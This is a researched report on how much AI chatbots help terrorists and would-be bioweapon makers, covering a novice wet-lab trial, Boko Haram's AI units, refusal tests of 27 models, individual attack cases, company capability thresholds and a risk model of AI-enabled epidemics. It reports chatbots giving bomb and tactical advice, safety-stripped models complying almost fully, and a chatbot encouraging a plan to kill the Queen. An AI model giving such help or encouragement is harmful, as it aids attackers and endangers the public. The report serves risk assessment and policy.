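The models in the trial are more than a year old, and no trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have been published. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that four new leading models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti wants such trials twice a year, though each result would still be slightly out of date when published.

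The evidence about current models comes from tests that did not include novices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, because the planning errors were a real obstacle and removing them should help at least some people.

Other results suggest that AI remains weaker at the judgement that scientists develop with experience. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory projects in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agents received the project's records up to the point where the scientists had to choose what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. The agents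 were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Some of the low score may reflect reasonable choices that differed from the laboratory's. However, when given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

A trained scientist can often supply the missing hint, but a novice usually can't. If the pattern holds outside drug discovery, today's models may help skilled people more than beginners, whereas the usual fear is that AI will turn amateurs into experts.

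OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test a more basic ability, interpreting raw data from routine laboratory work. Older tests mostly used clean images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas real work includes many failed experiments and conflicting observations. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges that models still fall short in places.

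A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT also found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These researchers already have the hand skills, so something else must limit them, perhaps just the time that experiments take. Their experience is at best indirect evidence about beginners.

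Even a large effect in a future trial would not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions, and the same kind of forecasters had just been wrong about the trial. But it makes sense that the risk would rise less than novices' success rate if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

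The trial left out most of the other barriers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything themselves, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks that they never had to combine into one project. They also did not have to hide. All of this made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Breivik prepared for a year or more. They could not study at home, and most had no strong reason to persist after a failure. It's difficult to say whether the trial overstates or understates what a determined novice could do, and Righetti acknowledges that nobody knows yet.

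### Which of these did Aum lack?

Aum had university-trained scientists, so it was not short of people who could answer scientific questions. AI shows some of its largest gains over the internet in answering such questions, which is the help Aum needed least.

Aum Shinrikyo's laboratory work was poor, and its planning was much worse, especially if its anthrax team knowingly used a harmless strain. An AI system could in principle have improved both, but it would have helped more with the planning than with the practical work.

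But Aum's strangest failure, its decision in 1990 to go ahead despite its own animal tests, fits none of the three categories. Good advice would only have repeated what the tests had already shown. The cult atmosphere Rosenau describes explains the decision better than a lack of hands-on skill does. A leader who ignores his own scientists' results has no obvious reason to listen to a chatbot, though a better-run group might.

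The 2025 trial is also a poor model of Aum. Its participants were beginners working alone for eight weeks, whereas Aum had a trained team and several years. The experiment closest to Aum's situation would give AI to a small team of trained scientists working slightly outside their own field. Righetti thinks researchers should start designing trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research would need closer oversight because it could be dangerous.

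## What have violent groups and individuals done with AI so far?

Jihadist fighters, school attackers and would-be bombers have all used chatbots, mostly to learn about weapons, plan attacks or write about them. All the attacks described below were conventional, and in most of them it is hard to show that AI changed the result. The best evidence that AI helps comes from an armed movement in Nigeria that was already very deadly without it.

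### Boko Haram's AI teams

Boko Haram began its insurgency in 2009 and has split into two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at Cambridge University, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, for which she held 57 interviews with 27 former members. Until then, researchers had mostly judged such groups' use of AI from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). They thought the groups used AI largely for propaganda.

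The former members described much more practical uses. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they named six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Before attacks, they asked about captured weapons they didn't recognise and how to make their bombs more powerful. During attacks they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they went over what had gone wrong. One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, then learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

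Some of the questions seemed innocent. Fighters who had seen motorcycles jump in a film asked AI how to do it, so that they could cross the army's trenches. Even with the advice, they had to practise repeatedly before they could do it in an attack, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

Both factions created special units of between five and 20 people to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain. Operatives linked to the Islamic State and other jihadist contacts provided the training. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes one session where dozens of members sat around a big screen while consultants they called "the white guys" explained how to use chatbots. A former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo.

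Boko Haram's teams were made up of bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. The people using AI therefore already knew a good deal about weapons, which makes them more like Aum Shinrikyo than like the students in the 2025 laboratory trial. But Boko Haram seems to have been better than Aum at learning from failure. Its teams reviewed attacks that had gone badly, whereas Aum's leaders ignored their failed tests.

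Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional. Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons in interviews, but that falls far short of a weapons programme. The group already kills many people with guns and bombs, so it has less reason than Aum had to try something difficult. Its behaviour so far fits the view that easier access to expertise leads first to better conventional attacks. This evidence is early, though, because nearly all the testimony concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

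### How far can the testimony be trusted?

Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that getting people to talk takes a lot of trust-building. She spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice if their story changed. Former members of both factions described dedicated units and outside trainers. Because the factions are rivals, they are unlikely to have agreed on a story.

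However, there are no chat logs to compare with what people remembered. Former fighters may exaggerate how advanced their group was, or attribute their own choices to AI to avoid responsibility. Those who leave a movement and agree to talk may also differ from those who stay. The AI companies could in principle check some of the claims against their records, if they could identify the accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who wants companies and governments to pool such information, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the interviews alone are "not perfect" but could be very valuable when combined with other intelligence.

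The dates of the interviews are a little uncertain. France 24 places the latest ones in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner says that Juelich held them in 2025 and 2026. Mid-2025 is more likely to be the date of the latest AI use that anybody described, since eNCA reports that only one former militant could speak about use as late as 2025.

It is even harder to tell how much AI helped. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage from her report, in which she writes that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement could have enabled. Both statements can be true if the group could have made the same improvements without AI, only more slowly, but the second alone gives a much more alarming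 impression.

Even if the bombs became more powerful after the group began to use AI, AI may not have been the cause. The bomb-makers had also had another year of practice by then. Jihadist networks have long passed on weapons skills, and the foreigners who brought laptops may have brought other advice. Separating these influences would require comparing similar units with and without AI, and no such comparison exists. The former members' enthusiasm is weak evidence that AI helped, because participants in the 2025 laboratory trial also had strong opinions about how much AI helped, and those opinions did not match the results.

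The study is therefore good evidence that a large terrorist organisation adopted AI early and took it seriously. It is only fair evidence that AI improved the group's attacks, and it gives no basis for saying by how much. Juelich also infers that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State. This is plausible because the network shares its techniques, but her interviews covered only Nigeria.

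### Testing what chatbots will answer

In a test published in July 2026 as *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses, or about 90 per model. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then answered anyway. The organisation judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help.

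DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the share at 32% but introduces it as a third of chatbots. The figure is a share of responses, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of chatbots are safe. It also includes two models from which somebody had removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of prompts, and every compliant answer from those two was usable, the share for the other 25 was:

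(27 × 0.32 − 0.89 − 1.00) ÷ 25 ≈ 27%

The two altered models therefore explain only a little of the result. But the average over 27 models doesn't represent what people use, because most of the models were ones anyone can download, while most of the public uses a few chatbots run by large companies.

Tech Against Terrorism wrote the questions, set the standard and graded the answers. "Usable" meant that an answer gave help beyond what a web search would easily find. The organisation knows terrorist cases well, which qualifies it to judge. But it also campaigns for more such testing and offers to help developers with it, so the result would be more convincing if outside graders had scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

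A second test supports the same conclusion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots assisted them, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Claude, the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the plans, refused in 68% of its responses.

Both tests examined only the answers, not whether anyone could use them. An answer can lead to an attack only if it is correct and the person recognises that it is, which beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial often could not do. The person also needs the materials, the skill to follow the advice and enough time before anyone stops them.

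The tests may also understate the help that attackers get. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. It calls the result a conservative floor. Its director, Adam Hadley, told DW that he worries less about a chatbot as a manual than as a "bomb-making coach". The test measured single answers, so it provides little evidence about coaching.

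### Individual attackers

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of publicly known cases where terrorists, extremists or other mass attackers got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. It counts deaths in attacks where someone used AI, whether or not the AI made a difference. The average is a little over two deaths per case, close to the 1.9 per terrorist attack worldwide in 2025. The total is less than half the death toll of the Oklahoma City bombing.

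In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) report a notable rise in cases that year, based on their own database. Plotters used AI to learn, refine their tactics and create pictures of the attacks they had in mind. Some rise was bound to happen as chatbots became common, just as plotters took up search engines and smartphones when everyone else did. Even so, the number of completed, failed and foiled attacks in the European Union fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to ASIS International, and most involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods.

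To show that AI changed the outcome of a case, investigators would have to establish that the AI's advice was correct, that the attacker used it, and that he could not easily have found it elsewhere. Public records rarely contain enough evidence to establish all three.

On 1 January 2025 a man set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas and died by suicide. The police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it, though AI probably made little difference. The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, includes the case. He was a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, which McVeigh had failed to join. Although he had more military training than McVeigh and a chatbot, his explosion killed nobody else and left seven people with minor injuries. He may not have wanted to kill others, since his notes called the explosion a wake-up call and not a terrorist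 attack.

The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is a better candidate for an attack that AI helped, because the bomber allegedly used a chatbot to research explosives. The bomb killed only him. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying him with materials, which a chatbot could not have done. AI may have saved the bomber some time, but no public evidence shows that he would have failed without it.

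The deadliest bombing publicly alleged to have involved AI seems to be the one in Delhi in November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cites reports of a May 2026 charge sheet in which Indian investigators allege that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. The fatal explosion was in a car, so the advice may have concerned a weapon that played no part in the attack. A court has yet to test the allegations.

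Two French cases ended before any attack. Police arrested a 17-year-old in the Sarthe region who had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, investigators allege that a Tunisian man used ChatGPT to research bombs for an attack in Paris on the Louvre and the Jewish community. Nobody knows whether either suspect would have built a working weapon, and the same is true of the ricin plotters, who acted before chatbots were available.

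Other attackers chose weapons that need no technical knowledge. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed pupils at his school, all of whom survived. Court records show that he had researched the attack with ChatGPT, and he also used it to draft his manifesto, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The man accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 also allegedly planned the attack with ChatGPT's help. People carried out such attacks long before chatbots existed, often with more victims. AI might have made these attackers better prepared, but they could have stabbed or shot people without it.

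The cases with the loosest connection to AI barely involve planning. DW mentions the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025, who had ChatGPT make pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. Neither request would help anyone start one. A count of every crime in which a suspect talked to a chatbot would therefore reflect the popularity of chatbots more than uplift.

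### Encouragement and warning

A chatbot can influence an attacker without teaching him anything about weapons. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. The French teenager and his lawyer said that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation, though a defendant has a reason to shift some of the blame.

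If chatbots do strengthen people's resolve, they increase the number of people who want to attack, and tests of technical help don't measure that part of the threat model. The evidence that they do is thin. Chail was mentally ill, and his sentencing judge accepted that he had begun to think about killing the queen before he started using the chatbot. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, sees a more limited change. Extremists in war zones used to contact sympathisers over social media and coach them through an attack, and he told DW that lone actors now get some of that support from AI.

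Conversations with chatbots can also reveal an attacker's plans. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that the attacker had allegedly planned it with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did not contact the local police despite recommendations from its own safety team. The province has said it will sue OpenAI. Contacting the police might not have prevented the shooting, since they would still have had to judge how serious the threat was. But OpenAI had a warning in its records, much as McVeigh's friends had one in 1995, and neither warning reached the police in time.

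*AI and Bomb Plots*, a GovAI technical report, separates AI's effect on bombers' skill from its effect on how easily the authorities can catch them. Plotters who get advice from a model have less need to contact other people, any of whom might be an informant. This would have made little difference to McVeigh, who told his friends about the plot because he wanted help and approval. It matters more for isolated beginners, who once had to ask strangers online. Whether they become easier or harder to catch depends on whether anyone reads what they type, and a model that runs on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with a company.

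### The sceptics' case

In May 2026, two months before Juelich published, three British security researchers argued that the danger from terrorists' use of generative AI was often overstated. They said terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. AI can make terrorists' propaganda and research more efficient, but the researchers saw little evidence that it had made attacks more capable, and no evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a new kind of weapon. CSIS takes up their complaint that such fears are "often shaped by speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use".

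History also supported their view. Warnings about terrorist cyberattacks, including one from President Obama in 2009, followed the fears about al-Qaeda and chemical weapons. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and attackers in this period were killing people with knives and vehicles.

Juelich's study rebuts part of this argument. The sceptics described terrorists' use of AI as limited, and suggested that jihadists in particular might distrust an algorithm's advice because they look to religious authorities. The former commander quoted in the study's title evidently saw no conflict between the two. The sceptics also pointed out that few people have internet access in some of the countries where terrorism is worst, such as Chad (only 13% in 2025). But a group doesn't need most of its members to be online. Boko Haram, which fights around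 Lake Chad, needed some laptops, a few trained people and commanders who would pass questions along.

Their own criteria might have led them to expect this, since a chatbot is cheap, easy to get and use, and able to answer questions about almost anything. The three saw terrorists' conservatism as a reason to doubt that AI would transform attacks, and the Cambridge study doesn't refute that. Boko Haram used AI to do familiar things better. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden, reads the evidence similarly. In *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (Leiden University, 2026), he calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and does not create new forms of terrorism.

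Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is beginning to close that gap. The individual cases give his argument little support so far. Many of the attackers used knives, guns or simple bombs, and none killed on a scale that would have been surprising before 2022. But these cases come from the first few years of chatbots. Arrests and trials come months or years after the conduct they reveal, so if the models of 2026 have made a difference, much of the evidence will not be public yet.

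Even small gains in efficiency can cause many deaths. CSIS expects AI to modestly increase the competence of less able attackers. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think that AI makes the likely scenarios only moderately worse, though they add that small gains can compound. Suppose an armed movement kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes it 10% deadlier. The extra 100 deaths a year would be more than four times the toll of Aum's two sarin attacks. The increase would be hard to detect in the statistics, because deaths in a war can easily change by 10% from one year to the next. The greatest harm from AI-assisted terrorism to date could therefore have come from conventional attacks in places like northeast Nigeria.

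### Which needs of 1995 does AI now meet?

The table compares the ways in which the attackers of 1995 met their main needs with what AI has done in the recent cases.

| Need | How the attackers of 1995 met it | What AI has done in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical facts | McVeigh bought books; Aum recruited scientists | Answered questions about weapons, sometimes beyond what a web search easily finds |
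| Advice on a particular problem | McVeigh experimented; Aum's scientists worked in teams | Helped Boko Haram with faulty weapons and tactics, according to former members |
| Practised skill | McVeigh had army service and some practice; Aum's scientists had laboratory training | Told people what to practise |
| Helpers | McVeigh had Nichols; Aum had about a dozen insiders | Replaced some human advisers, but did none of the physical work |
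| Materials and money | McVeigh and Nichols bought and stole; Aum's followers gave their property | Gave advice on getting materials, but not the materials themselves |
| Resolve | McVeigh had Waco and like-minded friends; Aum had Asahara | Encouraged a few individuals |

AI now clearly meets the first need. This matters most to people who could not find or understand books like McVeigh's, though the internet had already helped many of them before chatbots arrived.

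AI's ability to advise on particular problems is the more important advance. McVeigh could not ask his books questions, and Aum had to recruit people who could answer its own. Juelich told AFP, in an interview published by eNCA, that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new to jihadists. A group that once had to find a willing engineer can now get some of an engineer's advice for the price of a subscription. But Boko Haram still had its own engineers and bomb-makers consult the AI, presumably because they knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer.

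Army training is harder for AI to replace because it gives people practice and habits such as staying calm and following a plan. The fighters who wanted to jump trenches on motorcycles, for example, still had to do the riding themselves. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and that AI cannot remove these problems.

No group in these cases used AI in a serious attempt at a chemical or biological attack, so Aum's recruited scientists have no recent counterpart. Boko Haram comes closest to Aum in organisation, with money, technical staff and contacts abroad, but it used AI for the weapons it already had.

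## How do AI threat models use these cases, and what numbers do they give?

Threat models group attackers by what they can already do, because AI helps most when it provides something they lack. Righetti estimates that the chance of a lone actor causing an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, and that it would rise to about 1.0% if AI systems reached certain levels of ability and nobody took precautions. He bases some of his inputs on historical cases, but the most important one is largely a guess.

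### Classes of attacker

Righetti sorts possible biological attackers into five classes by staff and budget.

| Class | People | Budget | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5, with at most an undergraduate degree | $10,000 to $1 million | McVeigh and Nichols |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5, with relevant doctorates | $10,000 to $1 million | Bruce Ivins |
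| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | $1 million to $100 million | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Moderately capable group | More than that, perhaps with state support | $10 million to $1 billion | The South African and Iraqi state programmes |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team, probably with state support | $100 million to $10 billion | The American state programme |

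He lists Aum's spending beside the third class, and South Africa's and Iraq's beside the fourth. The other placements follow from his definitions.

Aum fits its class better by budget than by skill. Its $60 million is well within the class's range, but its leading chemist had only a master's degree and its virologist was working outside his field. An analyst who judged Aum's ability by its budget would have overestimated it.

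McVeigh and Nichols fit the first class in number and education, and just about fit it in budget. They never tried to make a biological weapon, so their case shows only that people in this class can finish a project lasting several months before anyone stops them.

Righetti models only the first two classes. He concentrates on individuals because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

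### Who do the developers' thresholds have in mind?

AI companies use coarser categories. They promise to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, and the wording of each threshold implies a kind of attacker.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the wording, which defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore reach High even if it helps no more than earlier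 chatbots did. Critical concerns experts and new threats. OpenAI was still using both levels in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cyber security.

McVeigh probably would not have counted as a novice in this sense, because his training was military. Neither level describes Aum's scientists, who were well above novices but wanted known weapons. This matters little once a model reaches High, since a model that could guide a novice would presumably help a trained team too. It matters more below High, because tests of AI agents on laboratory decisions suggest that current models may help skilled people more than beginners. A threshold based only on help to novices could miss a model that was already useful to a group like Aum.

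Anthropic has changed the wording of its thresholds several times. Its 2025 policy had a threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company added a higher one for help to moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, this threshold used to refer to moderately resourced teams with expert backing and now depends on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

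Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it shifts attention from the attacker to the expert whom the model would replace. Aum fit the old wording fairly well, at least in money, but it fits the new wording poorly. It did not need a world-leading specialist for the known agents it wanted, and a competent bacteriologist would have improved its program.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. In the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025), the critical level for CBRN weapons covers help to actors with low to medium resources, a range that certainly includes McVeigh's budget and probably Aum's. Helen King, a vice president at the company,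 said its models had not reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

Google DeepMind also considers who might steal a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Aum is a good example of both, since it had money, committed burglaries and had informants in the Japanese military.

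Each of these thresholds sets the point at which a company should act, but none comes with an estimate of how likely an attack is above or below that point.

### The six factors

Righetti tries to fill that gap for one threat, an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people and that at most five people start deliberately. He multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

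A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money, and L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work. O is the share of those who would still succeed outside a well-run laboratory while obtaining what they need and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The table gives his central values without any help from AI.

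| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Official statistics, mostly American |
| L: could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert judgement |
| O: would succeed in practice | 67% | 33% | 33% | Judgement, compared with past plots |
| R: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Judgement, compared with a few cases |
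| E: attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private interviews |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

Only the first and last factors have plenty of data behind them. For the first, Righetti takes American records of how many people earn relevant degrees and scales the figures up to the world. For the last, the number of deaths, he uses the history of natural epidemics, assuming that a deliberate one would be about as severe. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but this average depends heavily on a few disasters. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers it to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

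He had no large trial to use in estimating the chance of laboratory success. One published assessment put it at 55% to 75% for skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. A survey of specialists and forecasters implied 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for graduates. He settled on 20% and 1%. The 2025 laboratory trial has since provided some direct evidence.

Past terrorist plots affect this factor indirectly, through the estimate of how long people persist. Using bomb plots, biological cases and the survey, Righetti estimates that each doubling of the time required halves the number of people who keep going. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. About one in seven would last as long as McVeigh and Nichols did. The survey answers imply that 85% of the graduates who would succeed would be prepared to work for at least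 six months. To raise the total number who succeed by much, an AI system would therefore have to speed up the work enough that people who give up sooner could succeed.

The third factor has more historical cases behind it, but their success rates vary widely. START's database records 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 out of 48 (21%) succeeded. Attackers injured their target in two of 32 known plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War, while thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate robberies. Aum is also included, as a group that failed at production and release. These comparisons help rule out extreme values, but someone could use them to defend almost any estimate from 10% to 70%.

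The fifth factor, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, has the thinnest public support. It is itself a product of three guesses, about whether a suitable pathogen is known, whether the attacker chooses it and whether it spreads:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

Righetti rounds this up to 20%. He withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, which is reasonable but means readers can't check it.

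### How many people would try?

Past cases should be more useful for estimating willingness to attack than for estimating any other factor, but they provide little evidence about it. Righetti counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts on American presidents are about ten times as frequent, at roughly 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03 for science graduates, which is between the two rates.

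The choice has a consequence that we can compare with the record. If graduates who lack the skill are as willing as those who have it, then:

20 million × 0.03 per million = 0.6 attempts a year

That is 18 attempts in 30 years, compared with the two he counted, so most of the attempts in his model are ones that nobody has seen. His figure could still be right, because an attempt counts if it takes at least a month of effort, most people would give up soon afterwards, and abandoned plots seldom reach the newspapers. Specialists also told him that the true number of ricin cases in the United States could be more than 30 times the public number.

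The 1995 cases influence this factor only loosely. Some of his sources named Aum and Theodore Kaczynski as attackers who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available. That is plausible for Aum, whose leaders tried many kinds of weapons, but more doubtful for Kaczynski, who mostly picked individual victims.

### From six factors to 0.15%

The multiplication is short enough to do by hand. Before any help from AI, the expected number of attacks each year is:

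PhDs: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.0060

graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million ≈ 0.0020

others: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 per million ≈ 0.0007

These add up to about 0.0087 attacks a year. If each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the chance of a resulting epidemic is about 0.17% a year.

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds: a controlled trial finds that it enables an extra 10 percentage points of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and a panel of judges rates attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. He raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also assumes that people outside the PhD group become twice as willing to try, because they expect a better chance of success. He leaves practical success unchanged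 because he assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the newcomers being less able than the few who could have managed alone.

PhDs: 150,000 × 0.40 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.0121

graduates: 20 million × 0.11 × 0.33 × 0.06 per million ≈ 0.0436

others: 200 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.02 per million ≈ 0.0132

The sum is now about 0.069 attacks a year, and the chance of an epidemic is 1.4%. In this model, AI changes both how many attackers there are and who the typical attacker is. PhDs' share of the risk falls from about 70% before AI to 18% afterwards, when graduates account for 63%.

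The published results are slightly lower:

| | Before AI | With both thresholds crossed and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the rounded central values | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Simulated median | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Deaths per year, median | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths per year, 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Part of the difference is rounding. The summary table lists 33% for the practical success of graduates and others, whereas the detailed tables list 26%, which gives 0.16% and 1.1%. The summary also misleadingly labels the row as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", although Righetti's earlier calculations treat these figures as the share who succeed. Taking the label literally gives 0.17% before AI and 2.4% afterwards.

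The rest comes from how the simulation works. It draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies them, repeats this 100,000 times and reports the median. The ranges include a few very high values, which pull the average above the median, and some of the central values in the table are closer to averages. For instance, the range for deaths runs from 0.1 million to 10 million. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, but the table lists 2.5 million because the worst epidemics raise the average. Multiplying such values together will usually give a result above the simulation's median.

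The median is the wrong number for some decisions. Suppose the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 3%. The median is 0.2%, but the chance of an attack next year is the average, 1.1%. Righetti's headline figures understate the risk in the same way if his results follow the lopsided curve he uses for most of his inputs. His ranges would then imply average annual risks of roughly 0.35% before AI and 2.6% afterwards, and the average number of deaths would be about four times the median.

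He also considers a further threshold, at which AI helps attackers identify more dangerous pathogens. The median chance of an epidemic then rises only to 1.3% a year, but the median number of deaths rises to about 52,000, mainly because the epidemics would be worse.

### What the reviewers made of it

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, read a draft and gave their own values for each factor. Righetti reports a combined median annual chance of 0.1% before AI (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% afterwards (0.1% to 3.3%). The median number of deaths was 2,000 before AI and 8,000 afterwards.

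The specialists alone put the risk at 0.2% without AI and 0.6% with it, a threefold increase, whereas he expected a sevenfold one. They also thought about 350,000 people would become able to make a virus, compared with his estimate of 981,000. One wrote that the cost of equipment and access to it would still limit the increase. Another thought AI might have a stronger effect than others expected.

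The agreement between the medians is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had already read his estimates and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap. An earlier, larger survey of people who had not seen his numbers gave about 0.3%, rising to roughly 2%. That survey is more independent, but it also covered epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that forecasters had been wrong about novices, but there is no comparable test of their views on how many people want to start an epidemic.

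### Which factor moves the answer most?

The factors are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them for everyone doubles the result, but they differ in how far they might plausibly move. For PhDs, the 90% range spans a factor of 10 for laboratory success, 2.5 for practical success, and 100 for willingness, which runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. The range for the number of deaths also spans a factor of 100, but the number of deaths doesn't affect the chance of an attack.

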